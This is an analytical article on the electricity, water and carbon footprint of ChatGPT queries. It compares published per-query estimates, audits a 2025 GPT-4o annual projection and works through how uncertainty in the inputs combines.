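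Altman's blog post gives water use as 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) per query. The implied 0.95 litres per kWh doesn't match Azure, OpenAI's main host, whether or not power-plant water is included. Azure's cooling alone would use about 0.27 litres per kWh of building electricity, and adding water use at the average US power plant would bring the total to 3.41. The implied figure is closest to Google's, so it may describe cooling at sites that use more water than the average Azure building. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the post doesn't state which water use it counts.

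The figures of 4.2 and 29 mL come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report in which Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimated the carbon emitted and the water and land used in generating AI's electricity. For text, they multiplied 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day by 0.42 Wh each to get 383 GWh of electricity a year. They estimated that generating this electricity uses 3.8 billion litres of water, or 4.2 mL per query.

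The UN's estimate of 29 mL of water is for generating one image, and its press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), specifies "a single image". Several news stories have applied the figure to text instead, including Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*, which gives 29 mL as the water used by a standard ChatGPT prompt. The same article puts text queries at 3.8 billion litres a year, but 2.5 billion daily prompts at 29 mL each would use about 26 billion litres a year.

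The UN University factor of 9.9 litres per kWh is about three times the US average of 3.14 that Jegham and colleagues use for power plants, even though it leaves out cooling at the data centre. The gap arises mainly because Aczel and colleagues use a world average, which hydropower pushes up. They put four grids, including the United States, between 43% and 66% below that average, or at about 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kWh. Jegham and colleagues' figure is just under that range, so the two sources roughly agree about the United States but differ on whether to assume that the electricity is generated there.

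The highest recent figure comes from Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which reports 45 mL of water and 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token answer from the company's chatbot, Le Chat. The figures cover the manufacture of servers as well as their electricity, and two consultancies reviewed the study. Mistral did not publish the energy used, so litres per kWh cannot be calculated, but the ratio of water to carbon gives some indication of water intensity. One answer uses about 39 litres of water per kilogram of CO2-equivalent. Training the model and running it for 18 months used 281,000 cubic metres of water and emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or about 14 litres per kilogram, while Azure's factors give about 10.

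The difference is more likely to come from the electricity grid than from manufacturing. Le Chat's servers may run on a grid that emits little carbon but uses a lot of water, as in France, where nuclear plants generate most of the electricity. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that developing and using the model accounted for 91% of its life-cycle water, so manufacturing accounted for at most 9%. If the grid is the explanation, the 45 mL figure is little help in estimating ChatGPT's water use.

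### How a bottle of water became the standard figure

The comparison of chatbot use to bottled water started with Li and colleagues' GPT-3 estimates. In an April 2023 interview with The Markup, *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, co-author Shaolei Ren estimated that a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers used half a litre of water, depending on when and where the model ran. A later version of the paper widened the range to 10 to 50 medium-length answers per half litre, or 10 to 50 mL each. Both estimates include water evaporated at power plants.

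The same work gives a conversion factor that is still useful. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, recounts that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's US data centres evaporated an estimated 700,000 litres on site and took 5.4 million litres in total. Jegham and colleagues cite 1,287 MWh for that training run. Together these figures imply 0.54 litres per kWh on site and 4.2 in total, a little above the present Azure factors. The bottle estimate therefore used a reasonable conversion factor, and it was so large because it assumed so much energy per answer. At 4.2 litres per kWh, even its lowest figure of 10 mL implies 2.4 Wh per answer, about seven times Altman's average.

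In September 2024, the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside published a more extreme estimate of 519 mL of water for a single 100-word email written by GPT-4. Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* and many others repeated it. At Azure's 3.41 litres per kWh, that email would need about 150 Wh. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short answer from GPT-4, one of OpenAI's most energy-intensive models, uses 1.8 Wh, or about 6 mL of water at the same rate. The 519 mL estimate was therefore roughly 80 times too high, and no plausible water factor would explain the difference.

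### The argument over Google's five drops

Google calculated its 0.26 mL of water for the median query by subtracting the 0.02 Wh used for cooling and power conversion from the query's 0.24 Wh, then multiplying the rest by 1.15 litres per kWh. This is the on-site half of the water formula. Google described the result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL from Mistral and from Li and colleagues.

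Ren objected, telling The Verge, "They're just hiding the critical information." The Verge reported that experts thought Google had left out key data. The comparison was unfair. According to *Google study directly measures electricity water use and greenhouse emissions*, the GPT-3 estimates are 40 to 200 times higher largely because they include the water used to generate electricity.

Google's figure leaves out off-site water. At the US average of 3.14 litres per kWh, 0.24 Wh adds 0.75 mL, for a total of about 1 mL. At the UN University's world average, the total is about 2.6 mL. Google's figure therefore covers between a tenth and a quarter of the total.

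Andy Masley, a commentator on AI and the environment, concedes in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that Google phrased the comparison badly, but argues that on-site and off-site water together still come to about a tenth of the earlier estimate. The calculation above supports him if we assume average US power plants and take the low end of the earlier estimate, 10 mL. Comparing cooling water alone gives a similar ratio. Masley's *I might have found the specific way* puts the on-site part of the GPT-3 estimate at 2.2 mL per query for the average US site, about eight times Google's 0.26 mL.

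Both sides are therefore partly right. Google's water figure is unusable as a total, and a projection based on it would understate water use by a factor of four or more. But Google's energy measurement, converted to water using the same boundary as the older work, still gives far less water per query than the older work did.

### Place and season

The same query can use very different amounts of water depending on where it runs. Ren estimated that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's Asian data centres would have tripled the on-site water use. In a comparison by Jegham and colleagues, a long DeepSeek-R1 query used over 200 mL of water and emitted 17 grams of CO2-equivalent on DeepSeek's own servers, against 34 mL and 2.5 grams on Azure.

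Location explains only part of that gap. The estimated energy is 29 Wh on DeepSeek's servers and 7.4 Wh on Azure, a 3.9-fold difference related to hardware and response times. The water factors differ by a factor of 2.0 and the carbon intensities by 1.7. Multiplying the energy and water ratios gives an eightfold gap in water use. The paper's gap is only sixfold because it lists 34 mL for Azure, while its own factors give 25 mL.

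An operator can also trade one kind of water for the other. Evaporative cooling saves electricity, which is why Google uses it. Air cooling removes the on-site water but makes the fans and chillers work harder, and the power plants then evaporate more. If a site starts at 1.15 litres per kWh of computing and switches to air, total water falls as long as

$$\Delta\text{PUE} \times w_{\text{off}} < 1.15$$

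With average US power plants, switching to air cooling saves water unless it raises PUE by more than 0.37. With the UN University's world average, the limit is 0.12, which a hot site could easily exceed. Air cooling also spares the local aquifer but adds evaporation at the power plants. Google plans to use air cooling in new data centres where water is scarce, and expects its on-site water factor there to approach zero.

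A litre of water also matters more in a dry basin than in a wet one, so researchers use a scarcity-weighted footprint that counts it more heavily there. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the US West and Southwest hold roughly 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted footprint. By those figures, the average server there has about nine times the scarcity-weighted footprint of one elsewhere in the country. An annual total in unweighted litres does not show this difference.

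Season mostly affects on-site water use, because cooling systems evaporate more water on hot days. Google smooths this out by applying the previous calendar year's average, and a flat projection can do the same. But a fast-growing service handles more of its queries late in the year, when the northern hemisphere is cool, so the annual average slightly overstates its cooling water. The error is small for Azure, where cooling is 8% of the total.

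Water use at a single site in a bad year can differ much more from the average. Aczel and colleagues report that Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million litres in 2021, a drought year, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

### Carbon on the grid and carbon on paper

For carbon, the factor is the carbon intensity of the electricity, which companies may calculate in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting is based on the company's electricity contracts, so a kWh matched to a wind farm's output counts as nearly zero-carbon even if the data centre's supply came partly from gas.

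*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* gives both for Google's data centres:

| Year | Location-based | Clean-energy purchases | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.366 kg/kWh | −0.231 | 0.135 kg/kWh |
| 2024 | 0.345 kg/kWh | −0.251 | 0.094 kg/kWh |

Google's published 0.03 grams per median query uses the market-based factor. Dividing that by the query's 0.24 Wh gives 0.125 kg per kWh, about a third of the 0.3528 that Jegham and colleagues use in their GPT-4o projection. The difference comes mostly from the accounting method, since the location-based factors are almost the same, at 0.345 for Google and 0.3528 for Azure. On the location basis, Google's query would emit about 0.083 grams from electricity.

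The choice of emission factor also affects how fast emissions appear to fall. Google reports that emissions from the electricity used by its median query fell 47-fold in a year. The query's energy use fell 33-fold, and a 1.4-fold drop in the market-based factor accounts for the rest. The location-based factor fell by only 6%, so using it would have given a reduction of about 35-fold.

Supporters of market-based accounting argue that a company that pays for new wind and solar farms should get credit for them, and that this credit encourages others to do the same. The main objection is that annual accounting lets solar power bought at midday cancel out gas power used at midnight, and the contract may be for a different region. Google aims for carbon-free electricity around the clock, a stricter goal than matching its purchases to its electricity use over a year. Mistral AI recommends the location-based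 method for future audits of AI models.

For ChatGPT, the location-based figure is the better choice. An outsider doesn't know which data centres answer the queries or which electricity contracts cover them, and a company can assign its clean electricity on paper to whichever product it chooses. The location-based figure uses the grid average, which is at least public.

### Average and marginal emissions

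Both methods use averages, which divide total emissions among everyone who used the electricity. They can be used to estimate how much of last year's emissions to assign to ChatGPT. Estimating how much emissions would fall if people stopped using ChatGPT requires marginal emissions, which come from the plants that increase or reduce output as demand changes.

A grid that gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and wind at close to zero emissions, and 40% from gas at 0.45 kg per kWh, has average emissions of 0.18 kg per kWh. If the nuclear plants and wind turbines already produce all they can, a new data centre makes the gas plants run harder, so its marginal emissions are 0.45 kg per kWh, 2.5 times the average. The gap shrinks or reverses if the new demand leads someone to build a wind farm that would not otherwise exist.

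Extra demand from data centres sometimes keeps an old plant open. Aczel and colleagues give the example of the coal-fired Clover Power Station in Virginia, whose owners have postponed its retirement to 2045. A coal plant emits roughly a kilogram of CO2 per kWh, close to three times the US average.

None of the per-query carbon figures uses marginal emissions in this sense. Mistral AI calls its 1.14 grams a "marginal" impact, by which it means the impact of one more answer, excluding any share of training. An annual projection assigns emissions to a whole service, so average emissions are the right default. The result shouldn't be read as the emissions that would be avoided if the chatbot shut down.

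### Emissions from making the hardware

Manufacturing chips, memory and servers also causes emissions. To assign these to queries, an analyst spreads a machine's manufacturing emissions over its working life and divides by the queries it answers. Google does this and gets 0.010 grams per median query, which also includes a small amount from fuel that Google burns itself. Electricity adds 0.023 grams, and the total rounds to the published 0.03.

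Hardware makes up about 30% of the Google figure, but only because clean energy purchases reduce the emissions counted for electricity. With location-based accounting for electricity, the same 0.010 grams is 11% of the total. Hardware emissions come to about 0.042 kg per kWh of electricity used.

Jegham and colleagues leave out emissions from manufacturing hardware. They argue that these vary widely between suppliers, that nobody can tie them to a particular deployment, and that assigning them to queries without spreading them over the hardware's lifetime would inflate the result. They also note that suppliers and other indirect sources produced 66% of Microsoft's emissions in 2023, but that share covers far more than AI servers, so it can't serve as a multiplier for a chatbot. Google's number suggests that leaving hardware out understates total emissions by about a tenth, which is small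 compared with the uncertainty in energy per query. Mistral AI cautions that no reliable inventory of emissions from making GPUs exists yet and that its own figure for them is an approximation.

Mistral's 1.14 grams per answer is 38 times Google's 0.03. Differences in accounting explain a factor of three, since Google's figure rises to about 0.093 grams when it uses location-based electricity emissions and includes hardware. The remaining factor of 12 has to come from the energy per answer, the grid or the hardware. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at Azure's carbon intensity, the answer would have used 3.2 Wh. That is plausible for a large model on lightly loaded servers, but much more than current estimates for an ordinary ChatGPT reply.

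### One electricity total, converted several ways

The worked example of 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh each gave 310 GWh a year. The table below compares three water conversions, all with a PUE of 1.12. The low and middle cases are the two earlier conversions, which use factors from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* and from Jegham and colleagues, respectively. The high case combines Google's on-site factor with the UN University's world average for power plants.

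| Case | On-site factor (L/kWh) | Off-site factor (L/kWh) | On-site water | Off-site water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.40 billion L | 0.40 billion L |
| Middle | 0.30 | 3.142 | 0.08 billion L | 0.97 billion L | 1.06 billion L |
| High | 1.15 | 9.9 | 0.32 billion L | 3.07 billion L | 3.39 billion L |

The high total is more than eight times the low one, and off-site water accounts for nearly all of the difference. If ChatGPT runs mainly in the United States, the high case is unlikely, because its off-site factor reflects much heavier use of hydropower. Either the low or the middle case is defensible for American sites, depending on the grid and on how much reservoir evaporation the analyst attributes to hydropower, since reservoirs also supply drinking water and irrigation.

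Comparing water use with people's needs adds further variation, because papers choose different needs. Aczel and colleagues use a minimum of 20 litres per person a day for all domestic purposes, while Jegham and colleagues use drinking water, about 3 litres per person a day. The water in the middle case would meet the domestic minimum for about 145,000 people for a year, and the same volume would meet the drinking needs of about 950,000. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that gives only the number of people.

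Carbon varies less as long as the accounting method stays the same:

| Carbon factor | kg CO2e per kWh | Total for 310 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based, 2024 | 0.094 | 29,000 tonnes |
| *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | 0.332 | 103,000 tonnes |
| Jegham and colleagues, Azure | 0.3528 | 109,000 tonnes |
| Aczel and colleagues, world average | 0.42 | 130,000 tonnes |
| World average plus hardware at Google's rate | 0.46 | 143,000 tonnes |

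The three grid averages differ by at most about 26%. Using the market-based factor cuts the total by nearly three quarters, but that factor would apply only if ChatGPT's hosts had bought as much clean electricity per kWh as Google has.

The low end of a range should not combine the lowest water factor with the lowest carbon factor, because few grids are low on both. Aczel and colleagues found that Brazil's electricity, mostly hydropower, has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average but a water footprint 191% above it. If all 310 GWh came from Brazil's grid, the service would emit about 30,000 tonnes, about the same as with Google's market-based factor, but the power plants would account for about 9 billion litres of water, nearly three times the high case.

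## The 2025 projection for GPT-4o, rebuilt and checked

The best-known annual projection for a single chatbot model is for GPT-4o in 2025. Jegham and colleagues published it that May, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. They projected that it would use 392 to 463 GWh of electricity and 1.33 to 1.58 billion litres of water, and emit 138,000 to 163,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Most of the arithmetic holds up, but the projected number of queries is too high by the autumn, when it exceeds the number people sent to all of ChatGPT.

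### From queries to gigawatt-hours

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT queries, December 2024 | 1 billion a day | OpenAI's count |
| Given to GPT-4o | 700 million a day | Assumption |
| Growth, January to May | 20% a month | Reported rise in weekly users |
| Growth, June to December | Shrinking each month | Assumption, rates not given |
| GPT-4o queries in 2025 | 772 billion | Sum of the months |
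| Query mix | 80% short, 20% medium | Assumption |
| Energy per query | 0.421 Wh short, 1.214 Wh medium | Estimate from the speed of answers |
| Electricity | 391,509 to 463,269 MWh | Queries × energy |
| Water | 1,334,991 to 1,579,680 kilolitres | Electricity × water factors |
| Carbon | 138,125 to 163,441 tonnes CO2e | Electricity × carbon intensity |

The energy calculation takes two lines:

- 0.8 × 0.421 Wh + 0.2 × 1.214 Wh = 0.5796 Wh per query
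- 772 billion × 0.5796 Wh = about 447 GWh

This total is within the published range but well above its midpoint of 427 GWh. The ends of the range work out to 0.51 and 0.60 Wh per query, and the researchers don't explain how they got either.

The range is also too narrow, at about 8% on each side of the midpoint. The standard deviation for a single short query is 20% of the estimate, and was 30% in an earlier version of the paper. The researchers' test of batch size gives a much wider spread. If OpenAI ran GPT-4o in batches of sixteen instead of the assumed eight, the annual total would fall to about 255 GWh, and batches of four would raise it to about 813 GWh.

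The paper's estimate for one person's daily use has a similar problem. The researchers assume eight queries a day and give 9.71 Wh, plus or minus 1.106, if all eight are medium-length. That margin is the single-query standard deviation of 0.391 Wh times the square root of eight, which is correct if the eight errors are independent. Response times do vary more or less independently, so slow and fast answers partly cancel out. But an error in the assumed batch size shifts every query's estimate in the same direction, so adding more queries doesn't remove it. The paper also gives 3.73 Wh for eight short queries, but 8 × 0.421 is 3.37, so the published figure probably has two digits swapped.

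### The abstract's shortcut

The paper's abstract squeezes the projection into one sentence. It takes a 0.42 Wh short query, scales it to 700 million queries a day, and arrives at the annual electricity of 35,000 US homes. The multiplication gives a much smaller number:

- 700 million × 0.42 Wh = 294 MWh a day
- 294 MWh × 365 = 107 GWh a year
- 107 GWh ÷ 10.8 MWh per home = about 9,900 homes

The 35,000-home comparison comes from the full projection. Growth during the year triples the number of queries, from 256 billion to 772 billion, and the medium-length queries raise the average energy per query by another 38%. Together these make the full total 4.2 times the abstract's. Working backwards from the abstract's sentence gives 1.5 Wh for a short query, three and a half times the researchers' estimate.

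The abstract's other two comparisons have the same fault. At 107 GWh, the water would meet the drinking needs of about 330,000 people instead of 1.2 million, and the forest needed to absorb the carbon would be just over a quarter the size of Chicago.

### Two water factors

Multiplying the two electricity totals by Azure's combined water factor of 3.41 litres per kWh (3.142 of it off-site) reproduces the published water totals to within 0.01%. Multiplying the same electricity totals by the carbon intensity of 0.3528 kg per kWh reproduces the carbon totals to within a tonne.

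Version 5 of the paper, however, lists an off-site factor of 4.35 for Azure and keeps the annual water totals calculated with 3.142. With 4.35, GPT-4o's annual water use would be 1.81 to 2.14 million kilolitres, 35% more than published. The researchers seem to have updated the water figures for single queries but not the annual projection. The newer factor gives the 34 mL they list for a long DeepSeek-R1 query on Azure, while the older one gives 25 mL.

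The newer factor is probably better for American power plants because, unlike 3.142, it falls within the range derived from the UN University's figures for a group of grids that includes the United States.

People can therefore quote different numbers for the paper's estimate of water use per query. A short GPT-4o query uses 1.4 mL with the older factor and 1.9 mL with the newer one. Scott Logic gives 1.2 mL, which matches neither and may be a rough reading from the paper's logarithmic chart of water per query.

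The electricity projection did not need the same update, because the estimates for short and medium GPT-4o queries barely changed between versions. The estimate for a long query rose from 1.788 to 2.875 Wh, but the projection includes no long queries.

### Rebuilding the growth curve

The paper gives monthly growth rates only up to May, and its 700 million queries a day could be the level for either December 2024 or January 2025. If January averaged 700 million, the first five months contain 158 billion queries, leaving 614 billion for the 214 days from June to December, an average of 2.87 billion a day. If 700 million was the December level and January was 20% higher, June to December must average 2.72 billion a day. Either way, at least three quarters of the projected queries come after May, when the paper appeared.

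A simple way to fill in the missing months is to shrink the growth rate by the same proportion every month. If the curve starts from 700 million in January, each month's rate must be about 95% of the previous one to reach the published total, and GPT-4o's queries are still growing by 14% a month in December. If it starts from December 2024, the proportion is about 82%, and growth slows to 5%. The table gives both curves in billions of queries a day, next to the volume for all of ChatGPT's consumer plans.

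| Month | GPT-4o, if January is 0.70 | GPT-4o, if December 2024 is 0.70 | All ChatGPT models, consumer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.70 | 0.84 | not published |
| May 2025 | 1.45 | 1.74 | not published |
| June 2025 | 1.73 | 2.03 | 2.63 |
| July 2025 | 2.04 | 2.30 | 2.57 |
| October 2025 | 3.21 | 2.99 | about 2.9 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | 4.19 | 3.33 | about 3.1 (estimate) |
| Queries in the year | 770 billion | 775 billion | about 850 billion (estimate) |

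The estimates for October and December assume that each user sent as many queries as in July.

### What happened in 2025

The growth assumption was close to actual growth in the first half of the year. ChatGPT's daily queries grew from about 1 billion in December 2024 to 2.63 billion in late June, or roughly 16% a month compared with the assumed 20%.

The result held up better than the evidence for the assumption behind it. The researchers based their 20% monthly growth rate on a reported rise to 800 million weekly users by April, but OpenAI didn't announce that level until October. The number of users grew by only about 13% a month up to July, and an increase in queries per person made up part of the difference.

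The projection quickly became inaccurate after June. If use per person stayed at its July level, total queries grew by about 3% a month in the second half of the year. For the projection to hold, GPT-4o alone would have had to average between 2.7 and 2.9 billion queries a day over those months, more than the daily total for all models on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June.

In August, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. If GPT-4o had answered 70% of the roughly 410 billion queries ChatGPT received through July, it would have handled about 290 billion. At 0.58 Wh each, those queries would have used about 170 GWh, less than half the lower end of the published range. Any use of GPT-4o after July would add to that total.

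A later version of the paper added estimates for GPT-5 but kept the GPT-4o projection. By then, the assumption that GPT-4o would remain the default all year was false.

The projected 772 billion queries are close to the roughly 850 billion that all of ChatGPT handled in 2025, but only by luck. The projection assumed growth that was too fast, which happened to make up for counting only 70% of queries. Still, the published 392 to 463 GWh is best read as a rough total for all of ChatGPT in 2025, though other totals are also reasonable. Altman's 0.34 Wh per query gives about 290 GWh for the same 850 billion queries. The researchers' own estimates give about 680 GWh if GPT-5 answered everything from August on, with minimal reasoning and the same mix of short and medium queries.

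### How well the energy per query holds up

Altman's average of 0.34 Wh is about 19% below the 0.42 Wh for a short query and 41% below the 0.58 Wh that the projection uses. Jegham and colleagues attribute his figure to GPT-4o in talk slides about the paper, though his post named no model.

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft simulated full servers, which provides a better check. Their daily total implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query. The answer lengths are also comparable, since the 80/20 mix averages 440 tokens and their simulation drew lengths from an exponential distribution with a median of 300 tokens and a mean of about 433. At 0.56 Wh each, 772 billion queries would use roughly 430 GWh, or about 560 GWh with their allowance for idle time, networking and spare machines.

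The Microsoft group directs its criticism of inflated estimates mainly at tests without batching, and it considers the 0.42 Wh figure consistent with its own results.

The agreement on GPT-4o does not extend to the open models that both papers cover. In an earlier version of their table, Jegham and colleagues estimated that a short query to Llama 3.1 405B uses 1.99 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues simulate 0.39 Wh for the same model and cite a measurement of 0.21 Wh from the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which used slightly longer answers. Even if that measurement covers only the GPUs, and the rest of the data center more than doubles the energy used, Jegham and colleagues' estimate from response times is still about four times too high.

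Comparing two smaller Llama models makes the cause fairly clear. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, and the researchers assume the same kind of server for both, yet they estimate 1.10 Wh for one and 0.25 Wh for the other. The gap has to come from how fast the hosting companies' services answered. GPT-4o answered quickly, which is probably why its estimate is close to the others. The method's success with GPT-4o is therefore a poor reason to trust it for slower models.

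The researchers call their split of 80% short and 20% medium queries conservative. Their average answer is 440 tokens long, well above the 270 or so in the real conversations that Epoch AI used. A straight line through the short and medium estimates gives 0.39 Wh for a 270-token answer, which would lower the annual total to about 300 GWh. But the split leaves out pasted documents and other long inputs, which would raise the total.

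Besides the missing idle GPUs and the fixed power assumed for the rest of the server, the researchers acknowledge three other limits:

- They use regional or national averages where a data centre publishes no figures of its own.
- They judge the size of secret models such as GPT-4o from how those models perform.
- They cover text only, and expect images, audio and video to use more energy.

All five concern the energy of a query or the factors applied to it. The limitations section doesn't mention the growth curve or GPT-4o's share of queries, which caused the largest error in the projection.

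### Homes, drinking water and a forest

The paper compares its totals to everyday quantities, nearly always using the lower end of the range. Dividing each total by the number of homes, pools or cars gives the amount the researchers assumed for each one.

| Comparison in the paper | Assumed amount for each |
|---|---|
| 35,000 US homes | 10.8 MWh of electricity a year |
| 50 inpatient hospitals | 7,631 MWh a year |
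| 325 universities | 1,202 MWh a year |
| 500 Olympic swimming pools | 2,500 kilolitres |
| Drinking water for 1.2 million people | 3 litres a day |
| 30,000 petrol cars | 4.6 tonnes of CO2e a year |
| 2,300 flights from Boston to London | 60 tonnes of CO2e |
| 138,000 acres of US forest | 1 tonne of CO2 absorbed a year |

The comparison with 35,000 homes uses a sound figure for a home's electricity use but leaves out how many people share the projected 447 GWh. Divided among the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in July 2025, it is 0.64 kWh per person for the whole year, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for 64 hours. The total is also about 0.1% of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2024. Both figures make the projection seem much smaller than the comparison with homes does.

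The 325 universities are almost certainly 325 university buildings. Each would use 1,202 MWh a year, which is as much as 111 homes and far too little for a campus. The talk slides cite a US government survey of commercial buildings for the comparison, and such surveys count individual buildings.

The projected water use would meet the drinking needs of 1.2 million people, or the basic domestic needs of about 183,000 at the UN University's minimum of 20 litres per person a day. The water that evaporates at the data centres, leaving out the power plants, would cover the drinking needs of about 94,000 people. The researchers also refer to the drinking needs of "millions of people", which their own total doesn't support.

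A forest the size of Chicago would need a year to absorb GPT-4o's projected emissions for 2025. That area sounds enormous because trees absorb carbon slowly, at about a tonne per acre each year. The same emissions equal those of 30,000 cars, a small fraction of the cars in Chicago. The forest would have to be new, because existing trees are already absorbing carbon and can't offset anything extra.

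The flight comparison depends on the aircraft. Sixty tonnes of CO2 per flight corresponds to about 19 tonnes of fuel, which is low for the large jets common on Atlantic routes. Assuming a larger plane could halve the number of equivalent flights.

Some of the paper's smaller comparisons are wrong. The researchers equate eight medium GPT-4o queries, which use 9.71 Wh in total, with fully charging two smartphones. A current phone battery holds roughly 12 to 20 Wh, so that energy would not fill even one. An earlier version compares the energy used by a long query to OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1 with running a 130-watt television for 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers' estimates for those queries, 39 and 34 Wh, would power it for 18 and 16 minutes.

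## How much each input moves the total

The growth assumption was the weak point of the GPT-4o projection, but published totals for all of ChatGPT differ mainly because they use different figures for energy per query.

### One input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input and keep the rest fixed. The baseline is the worked example of 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.34 Wh each, which gives 310 GWh of electricity, 1.06 billion litres of water and 109,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year.

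| Input changed | Values | Annual total | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per query | 0.24 / 0.34 / 0.42 / 3 / 18.9 Wh | 0.22 / 0.31 / 0.38 / 2.7 / 17.2 TWh | 79 |
| Queries a day | 1 / 2.5 / 4.4 / 6.6 billion | 0.12 / 0.31 / 0.55 / 0.82 TWh | 6.6 |
| Share of long reasoning queries | 0 / 2 / 10 / 20% | 0.67 / 0.84 / 1.55 / 2.4 TWh | 3.6 |
| PUE | 1.05 / 1.12 / 1.40 | 0.29 / 0.31 / 0.39 TWh | 1.3 |
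| Water per kWh | 1.29 / 3.41 / 10.9 litres | 0.40 / 1.06 / 3.39 billion litres | 8.5 |
| Carbon per kWh, grid averages | 0.332 / 0.353 / 0.42 kg | 103,000 / 109,000 / 130,000 tonnes | 1.3 |
| Carbon per kWh, with Google's clean-energy purchases | 0.094 kg | 29,000 tonnes | – |

The row for long queries uses the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues. Its total starts at 0.67 TWh because their average ordinary query uses 0.73 Wh, including idle time and networking. The PUE row assumes that the 0.34 Wh estimate already includes a PUE of 1.12.

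The formula is mostly a product, so a 10% change in the number of queries, the energy per query or the carbon factor changes the result by 10%. These inputs matter to different degrees because some are more uncertain than others. A few other inputs have less effect. Raising the share of long queries by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, adds about 6% to electricity use, and raising Azure's on-site water factor by a tenth adds less than 1% to water use.

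The 79-fold range in the first row comes from the 3 Wh and 18.9 Wh figures, which describe answers that are unusually long or use a lot of reasoning. Without them, the row runs from 0.22 to 0.38 TWh, less than a factor of two. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the average answer is and how much reasoning it uses.

Kron found the same for a carbon estimate, where the largest unknown is the number of tokens per query. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the result a hundredfold. Kron's overall estimate is on the order of 10 grams of CO2-equivalent per query, which corresponds to about 28 Wh at Azure's carbon intensity and so fits a demanding task better than an ordinary chat message. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that estimate would come to about 9 million tonnes a year, more than 80 times the worked example.

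### Why errors multiply

When several inputs are uncertain at once, their errors combine. Write the annual total as a product of three factors,

$$E = N \times e \times m$$

where $N$ is the number of queries in the year, $e$ is the energy of an ordinary text query, and $m$ is the factor by which heavier queries raise the average above $e$. If the estimate of $N$ is 1.5 times too high and the estimates of $e$ and $m$ are each three times too high, the total is 13.5 times too high. All three errors are unlikely to be that large and to point the same way, however. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for independent quantities the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances:

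$$\text{Var}(\ln E) = \text{Var}(\ln N) + \text{Var}(\ln e) + \text{Var}(\ln m)$$

Suppose an analyst knows each input to within a factor $f$, meaning that the true value very probably lies between the estimate divided by $f$ and the estimate times $f$. If the probability is the same for each input and the errors are roughly lognormal, then

$$(\ln f_E)^2 = (\ln f_N)^2 + (\ln f_e)^2 + (\ln f_m)^2$$

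| Input | Known to within a factor of | $\ln f$ | $(\ln f)^2$ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Energy of a text query | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 47% |
| Query mix | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 47% |
| Annual total | 5.0 | 1.61 | 2.58 | 100% |

The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 5. The factors for the three inputs are judgements. The factor of 1.5 for volume is the ratio between the two estimates for late 2026, 4.4 and 6.6 billion queries a day. The factor of 3 for energy per query gives a range of 0.11 to 1.0 Wh around 0.34 Wh, which covers nearly all the recent estimates for an ordinary chat answer. The factor for the query mix is a compromise between the modest effect of 2% to 20% long queries and the 26-fold range in the GPT-5 estimates.

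OpenAI would reduce the uncertainty most by publishing the mean energy of all its queries, with a clear boundary. This would settle $e$ and $m$ together and leave only the factor of 1.5 for volume. Publishing an exact query count alone would shrink the uncertainty only from a factor of 5.0 to 4.7.

Converting electricity to carbon or water adds the uncertainty of the conversion rate. If carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour is known to within a factor of 1.3, the carbon total stays uncertain by a factor of about 5. If water used per kilowatt-hour is known to within a factor of 3, the uncertainty of the water total rises to a factor of about 7.

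The formula fails if the errors are linked. An analyst who assumes that people receive longer answers than they do will probably overestimate both the energy a text query uses and the effect of heavy queries. If those two errors always moved together, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 9.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Adding variances works for a simple product. Many projections also contain sums, such as several models with different shares, or inputs with hard limits, such as a share that cannot fall below zero. Analysts then usually turn to Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random inputs:

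1. Write down the formula for the total.
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution, for example a lognormal one centred on the best estimate.
3. Draw one random value for every input and calculate the total.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the totals and read off the middle one and the range that contains, say, 90% of them.

If two inputs are correlated, the analyst samples them jointly, so that a high value of one tends to come with a high value of the other, or with a low value if the correlation is negative.

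For the three lognormal inputs above, the distribution of the total can be calculated exactly, without a simulation. If "within a factor of $f$" means a 90% chance and the median total is 310 GWh, the total has a 50% chance of lying between about 160 and 600 GWh, and a 90% chance of lying between about 60 and 1,500 GWh. The mean is about 500 GWh, well above the median, because the total can rise much further above the median than it can fall below it.

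Two of the main studies of chatbot energy apply this method. Oviedo and colleagues treat a server's speed as independent of its power draw in their main analysis, and they got similar results when they separately tested a link between the two. Jegham and colleagues use a correlation of −0.3 between waiting time and generation speed, because a service that is slow to start also tends to generate text slowly.

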